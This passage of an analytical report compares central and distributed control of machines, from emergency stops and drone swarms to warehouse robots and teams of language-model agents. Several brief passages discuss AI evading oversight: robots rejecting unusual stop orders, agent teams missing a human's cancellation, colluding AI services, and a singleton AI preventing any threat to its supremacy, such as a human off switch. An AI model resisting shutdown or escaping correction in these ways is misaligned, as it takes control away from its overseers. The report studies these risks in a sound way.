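Local switches that turn machines back on also matter, as the heat plant showed, but they carry risks. Anderson and Fuloria describe prepayment meters with a button that releases about 20 kWh after the credit runs out, but they advise against giving everybody an unlimited "on" switch because people could use it to steal electricity.

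A second remedy is to require several people's consent. Suppose each supervisor has a 90 per cent chance of answering within a minute, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining any one supervisor's key. If any two of three supervisors can order a stop, the chance that enough of them answer in time is 97 per cent, and the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.03 per cent. Both figures are better than with a single supervisor, provided that the keys are kept separately and one trick cannot fool two people. But even a minute is too long for some emergencies, such as the last phase of the Spanish collapse, which took 38 seconds.

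The third remedy limits how many machines one command, or one day's commands, can affect. Anderson and Fuloria consider letting a second energy company take over meters if an attacker steals the first company's key. To prevent an attacker from abusing these takeovers, the regulator's equipment could allow only a few thousand a day. But such a limit can slow recovery as much as it slows an attack. At 4,000 takeovers a day, rescuing a company's four million customers would take 1,000 days.

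To compare the harm caused by delays, suppose a faulty update reaches 3,000 driverless cars and causes one crash for every 1,000 hours of driving.

| Way of stopping the fleet | Time until the last car stops | Driving in the meantime | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person sends one command | A few seconds | Under 10 hours | Less than 0.01 |
| Two people must agree | 1 minute | 50 hours | 0.05 |
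| Commands reach at most 100 cars a minute | 30 minutes | 750 hours | 0.75 |
| 50 crews visit the cars, at 10 minutes each | 10 hours | 15,000 hours | 15 |

In this example, requiring a second person's consent adds little burden, while relying on local switches alone would be reckless. The limit of 100 cars a minute falls between the two, but it avoids a sudden mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

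The requirements can also vary with the number of machines. Anyone beside a car could stop it immediately, one supervisor could stop 50 cars, and stopping the whole fleet could require two supervisors. This would keep the fastest switch available for the most common emergencies.

When a command isn't urgent, delaying it gives people time to notice an attack. Anderson and Fuloria propose 14 days' notice before a meter switches to prepayment. Ruter is introducing a shorter delay for signals to its buses so that staff can inspect updates first. It is also introducing firewalls and a way to isolate a bus from outside contact. However, a delay also holds up urgent repairs.

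A designer can also replace a compulsory stop with a weaker command. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that during a power shortage, the energy company could raise a household's price from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours instead of cutting it off. Each household would then decide what to switch off, and an attacker who took over the system would have less control over the supply. A price rise reduces demand less reliably than a cut, so a grid close to collapse may still need the ability to disconnect households. Britain's government later asked GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design layers of security to prevent all the meters from disconnecting at once, according to ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*.

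### Effect on the premises

The Polish attack weakens H2 and H3, because the grid operators could neither see the farms nor send them a stop command. The smaller heat plant is relevant to H4, because the attack there was itself a remote stop. It also shows the value of having people on site, who could undo that stop.

The farms strongly support D2, because their local controls still had fresh measurements when the operators had none. D4 also held, because the farms were small enough for the grid to survive losing all of them. D1 did not hold for the links. Most of the farms used the same make of remote terminal unit, and an attacker who chooses the targets can make separate machines fail on the same day, however rarely they fail in normal use.

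C3 becomes less attractive once theft is possible, because a system that one person can stop with one command is also easy for an intruder to stop. The Enercon case suggests how much can depend on a single link. Defenders of central control can propose shared consent and separate groups, but each gives up some of the speed and simplicity that made a single decision-maker appealing.

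## Drone shows and robot teams, and what a central planner gains

A central planner can often get more out of a group of machines than they can achieve independently. This is a drawback of giving machines as much independence as they can manage, which the attack on the Polish farms suggests doing. Drone shows, robot experiments and warehouses give some idea of how much a central planner gains, and when.

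### Why a central plan should never be worse

Suppose that each robot in a team follows a local rule, which turns what that robot senses into an action. A planner that receives everything the robots sense can work out what each rule would do and order exactly those actions. It can therefore match any set of local rules, and it may find a better plan. In symbols,

max E[R(π(o₁, …, oₙ))] ≥ max E[R(π₁(o₁), …, πₙ(oₙ))].

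Here oᵢ is what robot i senses, πᵢ is its local rule, π is the planner's rule and R is the team's result. One side uses the best local rules, and the other uses the best planner's rule.

A central planner can reduce total travel by considering all the robots and tasks together. For example, robot 1 is at the 5-metre mark in a warehouse aisle and robot 2 is at 0, with parcels at 3 and 8 metres. If the closest robot and parcel are matched first, robot 1 travels 2 metres to the first parcel and robot 2 travels 8 metres to the other, for a total of 10 metres. A planner would send robot 1 to the parcel at 8 metres and robot 2 to the one at 3 metres, so each would travel 3 metres, for a total of 6.

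The proof assumes that information, communication and computing cost nothing.

**Information.** If 100 robots each have a camera that produces 5 megabits a second, the planner needs 500 megabits a second to receive all the video. If the robots send only their positions, in 100-byte messages ten times a second, 0.8 megabits a second is enough. But the planner then lacks information that a robot's local rule can use, such as camera images of an oil spill ahead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

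*Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) gives several examples of the problems with relying on communication. Drones spread over kilometres may need to react to a gust before an answer can arrive. Robots exploring a cave lose their link when they turn a corner. On a battlefield, the radio signal can reveal where the robots and their operator are.

**Computing.** Ten robots with ten possible positions each have ten billion joint positions. A computer that checks a million of them a second needs almost three hours for a single moment of the plan, and each further robot multiplies the time by ten. Practical planners therefore take shortcuts. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, lists several, including prioritised planning, in which the planner routes one robot at a time and treats the routes it has already fixed as obstacles. This is fast but may miss the best plan, and a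 planner that misses it can perform worse than good local rules. According to the paper, such planning methods are also hard to scale once the model includes realistic robot movement.

### Pigou's two roads

The best-known example of the gains from central planning comes from road traffic. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, and the usual modern version has two roads between two towns. The long road always takes 60 minutes, and the short one takes 60x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

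The short road never takes more than an hour, so every driver who wants to save time chooses it. Then x is 1 and everybody takes 60 minutes. The average time is

60x² + 60(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = ½. A planner who sends half the drivers each way brings the average down to 45 minutes. Uncoordinated choice therefore costs a third more than the planned split.

The planned split does not last if drivers can choose their own road. With 1,000 drivers, one who switches from the long road to the short one saves 30 minutes. The switch also delays each of the 500 drivers already on the short road by 0.06 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, but the driver who switches bears none of that delay.

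This argument applies to selfish agents, and robots with a common goal are not selfish. A robot that tries to minimise the fleet's total time includes the delay it causes others in its calculation. Even without exchanging messages, 1,000 such robots could each choose a road by coin toss and average 45.015 minutes, about a second longer than under the plan.

Coin tossing works badly in a small team. Two robots choose the same road half the time, which raises their average to 52.5 minutes. If one robot tells the other that it is taking the short road, the average falls back to 45 minutes. The robots lack information about each other, but they can get it without a planner.

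Pigou's example does apply to robotaxi companies competing for the same streets. It also applies to robots that learn from individual rewards, like Bob's car, which tailgated because nobody penalized it for endangering Adam.

### Why the largest drone swarms are centrally run

*Drone Swarms* (Vásárhelyi, 2026) draws on its author's experience of building both centrally planned and decentralised swarms. His research group at Eötvös University in Hungary spent decades working on drones that fly like flocks of birds, each deciding for itself. The group flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters this way and simulated up to 5,000. He writes that its members "blindly believed" decentralisation was the only future for drone swarms.

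They founded a company in 2015, but large-scale demand turned out to be mostly for drone shows rather than self-organising swarms. A show needs as many drones as possible to follow an exact choreography at low cost, so the company turned to central control. Vásárhelyi observes that the largest real swarms, in shows and in military operations, are now centrally controlled, and that such systems can already handle several thousand drones.

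He gives several practical reasons:

- Each drone follows a set path, so the operator knows where it should be at any moment and can repeat the flight exactly.
- All decisions come from one piece of control logic, which makes the system easier to test and certify.
- The drones do not have to talk to one another or make complex decisions, so they can be simpler and cheaper.
- Operators find central control less stressful. In a distributed swarm they specify what the drones should achieve but not how, and few are willing to give up that control.

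He also doubts that distributed swarms scale as easily as researchers often say, because many drones reacting to one another can behave chaotically. A drone that only broadcasts messages gets no confirmation that the others have heard it.

Vásárhelyi is chief executive of the drone-show company CollMot Robotics, so he has a commercial interest in central control, but his conclusion goes against what his own group expected. The larger problem is that drone shows are close to an ideal case for a central planner. The operator knows the task in advance, the airspace is clear, and the computer can take hours over the choreography. His definition of central control includes flights that a ground station prepares before take-off, so the three drawbacks that undermine the proof are small in these shows. A robot team searching a collapsed building cannot prepare its routes in advance, because nobody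 knows what is inside.

He recommends a hybrid that keeps distributed control for tasks where it clearly helps, such as last-moment collision avoidance, resolving local conflicts and processing data on board, and leaves the rest under predictable central control. Air traffic is already managed in much the same way.

### Five ways to sweep a floor

Vásárhelyi argues from experience. Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, ran a direct comparison in simulation. Small ground robots had to visit every part of a square floor, four metres on a side and scattered with obstacles. The researchers divided the floor into 256 cells to measure the results. They tested five control structures:

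- **Random walk.** Each robot drives straight until it meets something, then turns. Nobody guides it.
- **Beacons.** The robots wander in the same way, but hovering drones tell them to move away when more than a quarter of the team is in one drone's view.
- **Hybrid formation.** Three drones with limited views organise themselves into a hierarchy and lead the robots across the floor in a line.
- **Central formation.** One drone that sees the whole floor leads the same line.
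- **Predetermined.** A planner that knows the floor in advance gives each robot its own lane, and one drone keeps the robots on course.

All the ground robots avoided obstacles by themselves, even under the most central structure, because the drones could not see the obstacles.

The table gives averages for eight ground robots over 150 runs of each structure. Unevenness measures how much the robots' time varied between cells, and zero would be perfectly even.

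| Control structure | Floor covered | Time steps | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 92.3% | 7,702 | 11.87 |
| Beacons | 91.5% | 7,817 | 12.26 |
| Hybrid formation | 99.9% | 4,101 | 6.55 |
| Central formation | 100% | 4,101 | 6.13 |
| Predetermined | 99.99% | 3,633 | 3.54 |

The two distributed structures took almost twice as long as the formations and still missed about a twelfth of the floor. Part of the extra time comes from the stopping rule. A wandering team cannot detect when it has finished, so the researchers ended its run only after no robot had found a new cell for a set period.

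**Scaling.** In an experiment by Jamshidpey and colleagues, centrally directed formations gained more speed from extra robots than a random walk did, the opposite of what supporters of distributed control expect. Going from four robots to 16 made the formations 4.6 times as fast and the random walk 1.8 times as fast. The random walk's coverage rose from 82 to 98 per cent, while the formations had already covered everything with four robots. With more robots, the random walkers also spent more of their time in cells that others had already visited. However, the floor stayed the same size, so the robots became more crowded, which hinders wandering robots more. The experiment also did not test hundreds of robots, a scale at which the central drone might run short of computing power or radio capacity.

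**Faults.** In another set of runs, the researchers disabled some of the eight ground robots early in the sweep.

| Control structure | None disabled | 2 disabled | 4 disabled | 6 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 94% | 91% | 82% | 61% |
| Beacons | 92% | 89% | 80% | 54% |
| Hybrid formation | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Central formation | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Predetermined | 100% | 79% | 59% | 38% |

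The wandering robots took two to three times as long to reach those figures, which therefore overstate the advantage of distributed control. After the same amount of time, the central structures had generally covered as much of the floor or more, although with six robots disabled all five were about equal.

The central teams lost coverage because their supervisors did not change the plan when a robot stopped, so no other robot took over its part of the floor. In the scaling runs, four robots in formation covered the whole floor in 7,840 steps. If four of the eight robots failed at step 400 and the other four started over with a new plan, they would finish at about step 8,240, not counting the time needed to notice the failure and regroup. The random walk with four disabled robots took 9,275 steps to cover 82 per cent of the floor.

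No supervising drone ever failed, so the most important test for the argument about single points of failure is missing. The random walk doesn't use a supervisor. In the hybrid formation, a ground robot that loses contact with its drones goes back to wandering, so a team that lost every drone should do about as well as the random walk. Other researchers have shown, in different tasks, that the self-organising hierarchy can also replace a failed leader.

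The comparison also sets good central planners against rather weak distributed ones. The robots that wandered did not tell one another where they had been. Jamshidpey and colleagues mention an earlier system in which flying robots took turns acting as beacons for the others and covered an average of 99.7 per cent of an area. A fairer comparison might use a team that divides the floor by exchanging messages.

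The most interesting result is that the hybrid formation was as fast as the team whose drone saw everything, with practically the same coverage, even though each of its drones saw only about a fifth of the floor. For this task, most of the benefit came from having a leader for the line, and a complete view added little.

### When a human takes a robot away

In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) simulated teams of four to ten robots doing tasks in a nuclear plant, such as mapping an area or moving barrels. None of the teams had a human who could intervene. In the central version, a planner with information about every robot assigned the tasks. In the distributed version, a program auctioned each task, and each robot bid its own estimate of the chance that it would fail.

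That chance depended on the radiation the robot had absorbed and the difficulty of the task, each on a scale up to 100:

chance of failure = (radiation + difficulty) / 200.

The simulated human took part in two ways. In "collaboration", the human steered a robot through its task, which cut the task's difficulty to a third of its original value. For a task of difficulty 60, a robot with a radiation score of 40 would then fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 50. In "intervention", the human took a robot away for an unrelated job, so its task failed and another robot had to do it.

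Each run contained seven requests that the team was able to complete. The table shows how many it completed on average.

| Team | No human | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 robots, central | 5.85 | 3.85 |
| 4 robots, auction | 5.85 | 4.63 |
| 10 robots, central | 6.45 | 6.20 |
| 10 robots, auction | 6.32 | 6.10 |

Small teams suffered badly when they lost a robot, while large ones had spares. Bolarinwa and colleagues advise designers to avoid human intervention if they can. That advice does not apply to emergency stops, because their simulation defines an intervention as making a task fail and includes no dangerous actions for a human to prevent. It therefore measures the harm an override does but none of its possible benefits. Designers who expect people to stop or borrow robots should still provide spares.

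Across all the runs, the planner and the auction did not differ significantly in failed tasks or completion time. One likely reason is that both took the most promising match available and never reconsidered it, so both could miss the six-metre plan in the warehouse aisle. A planner gains little from a full view if it uses the same shortcut as an auction.

How many robots one person can oversee also depends on the kind of decision. Bolarinwa and colleagues cite a simulation of surveillance drones in which an operator could effectively control up to three. Drone-show crews oversee far more, presumably because they check one choreography instead of responding to each drone separately.

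### Teams that change who decides

Designers can have a robot team follow a central plan while its link to the planner works and local rules when the link is down. Suppose a warehouse team completes 100 units of work an hour under the central plan and 70 under local rules, and the link works 90 per cent of the time. With central control alone, the team averages 90 units an hour because the robots stop whenever the link is down. Switching to local rules during those outages raises the average to 97.

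Zhou and Hunt use the term "facultative swarming" for robots that begin under a central planner and switch to local rules when computing power runs short or communication becomes dangerous or fails. The name comes from animals that adopt a behaviour only when conditions call for it. The switch can affect one congested corner of a warehouse while the planner keeps control of the rest.

Switching also reduces the team's yield, because the robots' maps and tasks diverge while they work separately and the planner has to reconcile them afterwards. If the link fails twice an hour and each return to central control lowers the yield by 4, the team in the example yields only 89, slightly less than under central control alone. Zhou and Hunt therefore require a margin before each change. If local control has a cost of 15 and the margin is 2, the robots leave central control when its cost rises above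 17 and return only when it falls below 13. Between those values they stay in their current mode, so a small fluctuation does not make them switch repeatedly.

In their simulation, a team with transport jobs could use an optimal central planner, a quicker but less exact one, or local rules. As the number of robots grew, the controller dropped the optimal planner once it finished fewer than 80 per cent of its batches in time, and the quicker one once it finished fewer than 50 per cent. It changed modes without flickering between them. But no simulated robots moved during a handover. Zhou and Hunt took computing times and costs from earlier benchmark runs, and based the figures for local control on a simple priority planner. The result supports the switching rule but does not show that a moving fleet can change over safely, and they warn of a "window of vulnerability" when some robots have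 switched and others have not.

Their formal rule also has the central planner order the switch to local control, on the grounds that the planner is still present at that moment. A planner that has crashed or just lost its link cannot give the order. For these cases, robots would need their own time limit, like the driverless car that pulls over after a period without contact.

Some of these switches are worrying for a human supervisor. A team that turns off its radios to avoid detection cannot receive a remote stop command. Zhou and Hunt suggest that robots could reject orders they judge to be corrupted, which would help against an intruder who has gained control of the stop command. But emergency stops are unusual, and robots that reject unusual orders might reject them too. A separate, authenticated stop channel would reduce that risk, provided the robots keep monitoring it.

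A self-organising hierarchy like the one in the sweeping experiment also falls between central and distributed control, but its robots start out independent and appoint a leader when they need one. Zhou and Hunt think the two methods could work together, so that a team cut off from its planner could choose a temporary leader until the link returns.

### Warehouses

The largest fleets of mobile robots work in warehouses. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. According to *DeepFleet*, a central coordinator issues tasks on each warehouse floor. The robots carry shelves or parcels along a grid, where hundreds of them can jam or deadlock.

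Amazon expects its DeepFleet models to cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent, but the paper tests only whether the models can predict where robots will go over the next minute. The researchers compared four designs on data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of the training.

The design with the best results on most measures used only information about each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, after allowing for differences in timing, and its estimate of congestion delays was off by 3.4 per cent. A model that treated the whole floor as an image was nine times as large, but its positions were off by 25 metres and its estimate of delays by 187 per cent. The models also differed in size and training data, so the gap may not be due to design alone. Still, a robot's next moves seem to depend mostly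 on its neighbours, which gives some support to letting robots choose those moves themselves.

Many companies run robots from several makers, which need a common communication standard. German industry associations publish one, VDA 5050, whose current version is *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026). It is a typical hybrid of central and distributed control. The central fleet control assigns orders, manages traffic, resolves deadlocks and decides when robots recharge. Each robot works out where it is, drives the route and reports its state. According to VDA (2026), this version is the first to take account of robots that plan their own paths.

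The interface limits how far a robot can drive after losing contact. Fleet control sends a route as a chain of points and releases only part of it at a time. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order, continues to the last released point and stops there. If fleet control releases 20 metres at a time and the robot drives at 2 metres a second, it stops within ten seconds of losing contact. A longer stretch lets the robot keep moving through brief gaps in the signal but delays the stop, as a longer time limit does for a driverless car. The planner can also avoid ending a stretch in a doorway or in front of a fire exit. A rule like this lets the designer choose the stopping places beforehand, whereas the cars in Wuhan stopped in traffic lanes, whatever the cause.

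VDA 5050 is not a safety standard. Commands for immediate action, such as cancelling an order, are sent on a "best effort" basis, so the messaging protocol does not confirm their arrival. Fleet control has to check the robot's next status report to see whether it carried out the command. An emergency stop therefore needs another route. Warehouse robots commonly have sensors that halt them when a person or an obstacle is in the way, and many have a stop button on the machine, both of which work independently of the planner.

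People on the warehouse floor may also gain new ways to direct a robot. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). A spoken request could make it easier to redirect one machine, but it can't replace the button because the robot has to interpret the request correctly.

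### Effect on the premises

The sweeping experiment is good evidence for C1 and C2 and against D3, because teams without a common plan took almost twice as long and covered less of the floor. However, the size of the loss depends on how well the distributed team communicates, and a wandering robot is a weak baseline. C1 also needs qualifying because drones with partial views led a line of robots as quickly as a drone with a full view, and Amazon's best predictions came from a model that used only data from each robot's neighbourhood.

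Vásárhelyi's experience supports C3, at least for flights that an operator can plan and check beforehand. D2 holds for the fastest decisions, since even the most centrally controlled ground robots avoided obstacles on their own. The experiments hardly test D1 and D4, because no supervisor failed or gave a bad order.

They also provide little evidence about H1 to H4. Removing a robot affects a small team more than a large one, but that loss has to be weighed against the harm a stop prevents, which the nuclear simulation left out. Warehouses keep planning central but put the most urgent stop on the machine itself, so that it works without a network or a planner.

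## Teams of language-model agents under a central coordinator

The coordinator in a team of language-model agents is usually another language model, which divides up a job and gives the agents instructions in ordinary sentences. Each agent reads its instructions, takes a step such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and chooses the next step. The coordinator often runs the same model as the agents, and it can misread a task just as they can.

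### Five designs with equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compares five ways of organising language-model agents.

- **Single.** One agent does the whole task.
- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Central.** A coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
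- **Distributed.** Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer together.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator directs agents that can also talk to one another.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight models on two more. They tested five designs for each pairing of model and benchmark, for a total of 260 configurations. Every design had the same tools and the same average budget of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per trial, so the tokens a team used for discussion left fewer for thinking. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with a central coordinator took about 28. The team therefore had roughly 170 tokens per turn, compared with 670 for the single agent.

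The table gives average success rates, some of them worked out from the percentage changes or results for each model in the paper.

| Task | Single | Independent | Central | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web search | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |
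| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Average | 46% | 38% | 44% | 46% |

In financial analysis, the central team's success rate was 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent's. In the planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The independent agents' success rate was 70 per cent lower, and the central team's was half the single agent's. In web search, distributed teams did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent, while central teams did almost no better.

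The usefulness of a team depends largely on whether the task can be divided. For a question about a merger, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third examines the effect on operations. A single agent can make a stone wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. For the same task, a centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

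The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so the result for any one model and design is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Where the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, distributed teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times, and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. These factors are not ratios of wrong answers, because an agent that fails about half its tasks cannot fail 17 times as many.

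The paper has two measures of amplification. One is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the fraction of tasks completed. The researchers put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. With the averages in the table, it is 1.15 for independent agents, 1.04 for central teams and 1.0 for distributed ones.

The researchers derived the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from the trace, the record of what the agents wrote and did, using token counts to estimate how much extra work resulted from coordination failures between agents. These estimates are hard to interpret because the researchers also classified the errors by type and found no coordination failures among the independent agents, which do not coordinate. Each design also has a single value for all six benchmarks, so the factor cannot show whether errors spread further in some tasks than in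 others. After allowing for the other measures of coordination, the researchers found that the factor had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66).

The classification of errors gives clearer evidence. Single agents overlooked something already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, and independent agents did so in 24 per cent. The rate was 11 per cent for distributed teams and 8 per cent for teams with a central coordinator.

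### How much the formula explains

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula with 20 parameters that predicts success from the model, the task and the measures of coordination. It explained 37.3 per cent of the variance in configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0 per cent, so the coordination measures added only 1.3 percentage points.

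The full formula was better at predicting the best design than at predicting scores. It identified the best design for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, compared with 54 per cent for a formula that used only the model's ability. But for each of three newer models in web search, it predicted that the hybrid design would do best, when a central or distributed team actually did better.

The researchers consider their most reliable result to be that extra agents help less once a single agent can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule held in 94 per cent of the cases they checked on the two smaller benchmarks. However, the formula's term for this ceiling is not significant once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The less surprising finding that tasks which suit one agent also suit teams remains significant. Office work does not fit the ceiling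 either, since single agents completed 63 per cent of those tasks and distributed teams still did better.

### Three meanings of "central"

"Central" can mean that one AI does everything, directs other AIs, or checks their work. The study supports these arrangements to different degrees.

The single-agent design, in which one AI does everything, matched or beat the centrally coordinated team on five of the six benchmarks. This is good evidence for keeping all the information in one place, at least when the task is short and its steps depend on one another.

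In the central design, the same coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. Kim and colleagues credit the checking, which can catch errors before they reach the final answer. The distributed teams fit this explanation, since their members check one another in debate and overlooked much less than independent agents did. The study therefore supports the value of checking more clearly than the value of directing, and a checker does not need the power to give orders.

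*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) gives better evidence about directing agents. In its experiment, teams of up to five agents wrote code. When tasks were assigned in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of one agent. When the agents claimed tasks themselves, it was 0.88 times, so adding agents slowed the work. But assigning tasks in advance does not require a coordinator during the work.

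### Distributed teams with clear responsibilities

Agents can also divide work more successfully if each one's responsibilities are clear. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds distributed teams around commitments. An agent that needs help proposes a piece of work to another, with a budget, a time limit and a test of completion. The second agent has no duty until it accepts. It must then do the work and report any problems. The first agent must monitor the work, check the result and find a replacement if the second one fails. An agent can pass on part of its work in the same way, but it remains responsible for all the work it accepted.

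The researchers compared these teams with ten other systems. Their main test, Claw-Eval, has tasks involving several online services, some of which fail. They divided the tools at random among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. With the small model Qwen3-4B, their teams scored 63.0, 18.7 points more than the best rival, AgentVerse, which has a central coordinator. With the stronger GPT-5.4, their teams scored 72.8, and AgentVerse was again the best rival, at 66.5.

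The new design's lead depended on the responsibilities assigned to its agents. When the researchers removed the delegating agent's responsibility, the score with GPT-5.4 fell to 60.4, below AgentVerse's. Removing the other agent's responsibility reduced it to 50.4. The test also suits distributed teams, because scattering the tools among agents forces them to delegate. With GPT-5.4, the new design tied for first on mathematics problems that one agent could solve alone and came second on programming problems.

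In these teams, every agent that delegates work acts as a coordinator, directing and checking a few others. That makes the team less dependent on any one agent but harder to stop. If a human cancels the original task, the cancellation has to pass from agent to agent, and an agent that misses it may keep working. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such autonomy may reduce direct human oversight, and they advise retaining it where the stakes are high.

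### Designs in between

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested a scale from 0, where a central system handles the whole task, to 1, where a distributed system does. In between, a coordinator splits the task into pieces and sends each to one system or the other, with a probability that depends on the position on the scale.

The study tested 15 positions on the range from central to distributed control, using five agents running the same model. In five of six comparisons, a position between the two ends had the highest average accuracy. On competition mathematics, for example, the best position scored 67 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the central system and 48 per cent for the distributed one. The exception was a set of reasoning problems, on which the fully distributed system scored 95 per cent.

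Splitting the tasks may matter more than which system handles the pieces. One of the best positions sent every piece to the distributed system, and another sent almost every piece to the central one, so mixing the two may not be what helped. On the reasoning problems, the central system scored 22 per cent when it received each task whole, and 75 per cent when a coordinator first split the tasks and sent it nearly all the pieces. However, the method of combining answers also changed, which may explain some of the difference.

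A hybrid of central and distributed control also did best in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026). Agents working in sequence outperformed those under a central coordinator by 14 per cent and, in a smaller pilot, those in a fully distributed design by 44 per cent. Weak models, however, did better with a coordinator.

### When the coordinator is wrong

Average scores can hide what happens when a coordinator fails. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the agents under a coordinator generally cannot see the whole task. They may therefore carry out a bad plan without noticing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coordinator's failure as having a larger "blast radius" than a worker's. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analyzed four kinds of work and identified the coordinator as the main source of fragility.

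Suppose ten agents each do one piece of a job, and each spoils its piece 2 per cent of the time. A coordinator catches 90 per cent of these errors, but on 2 per cent of jobs it issues a bad plan that spoils all ten pieces.

| | No coordinator | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one bad piece | 18% | 4% |
| Average number of bad pieces per job | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Jobs with all ten pieces bad | Practically none | 2% |

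The coordinator makes failures rarer but larger. This is worthwhile if one bad piece ruins the job, as it often does in a computer program, but not if the pieces are ten separate payments and the customer can easily correct one mistake.

A coordinator that is merely weak may do less harm. Kim and colleagues tested teams that combined strong and weak models from the same company on web search tasks. Teams with a weak coordinator and strong agents succeeded in 21 per cent of tasks with OpenAI's models, 23 per cent with Google's and 42 per cent with Anthropic's. Teams with a strong coordinator and weak agents succeeded in 19, 18 and 37 per cent. These differences are small, and the test did not cover a coordinator that an attacker had taken over.

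Faults can also arise in the messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), teams organised as a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 per cent of tasks when messages were faulty, while flat teams completed 53 per cent. The flat teams had an extra, direct route for the evidence they needed. A designer could add such a route to a hierarchy, so the result is stronger evidence for backup routes than for removing the coordinator.

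About 17 per cent of all runs failed without being detected in both the flat teams and the hierarchies, so the flat teams' advantage came mostly from preventing failures that somebody would have noticed. That helps a human supervisor less than the overall success rate suggests.

### Drexler's many services and Bostrom's single decision-maker

The more an AI coordinator can do, the more serious its mistakes become. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get the benefits of very capable AI without putting one agent in charge. His argument has four main steps:

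1. Developers build AI systems for particular tasks, and AI can increasingly automate the work of developing new systems.
2. Each system can be a service that receives a limited task, with limited time and resources, and delivers a result. It does not need lasting goals of its own.
3. Together, such services could provide the abilities of a superintelligent agent, including the ability to create new services.
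4. People can use some services to propose plans and others to criticise them. The services will find it hard to collude if they differ in training, information and tasks.

The third step is the most doubtful. Long jobs need something to join the services, and an AI that does this starts to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. People might build a single agent anyway, since dividing a job with interdependent steps cut the success rate by 39 per cent or more in the Minecraft tests. The fourth step needs real differences between the services, which copies of one model do not provide.

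The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for a single decision-maker in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI. He argued that separate powers may be unable to avoid arms races and other dangerous competition, even if all of them would be better off without it. A single agency could prevent such races. The problem resembles Pigou's two roads, where each driver's best choice makes the average journey longer. Bostrom also recognised that a singleton with bad aims could ruin a whole civilisation.

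As with the roads, Bostrom's argument is strongest for agents with conflicting interests. Even then, it does not require one AI to do everything. An agency at the highest level can enforce a few common rules and leave most decisions to others, much as every crew must follow the 2003 rule on TCAS but still flies its own aircraft.

An AI singleton would be hard to reconcile with a human off switch. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and a switch controlled by someone else would be such a threat. Humans could keep the switch only if they were part of the singleton.

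### How independent are copies of one model?

Drexler worried about services that collude, but agents can also fail together without any plan, because they make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculated how many independent forecasters a group of N agents is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. For copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, ρ was about 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth hardly more, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ. In a simulated betting market, ten copies chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy.

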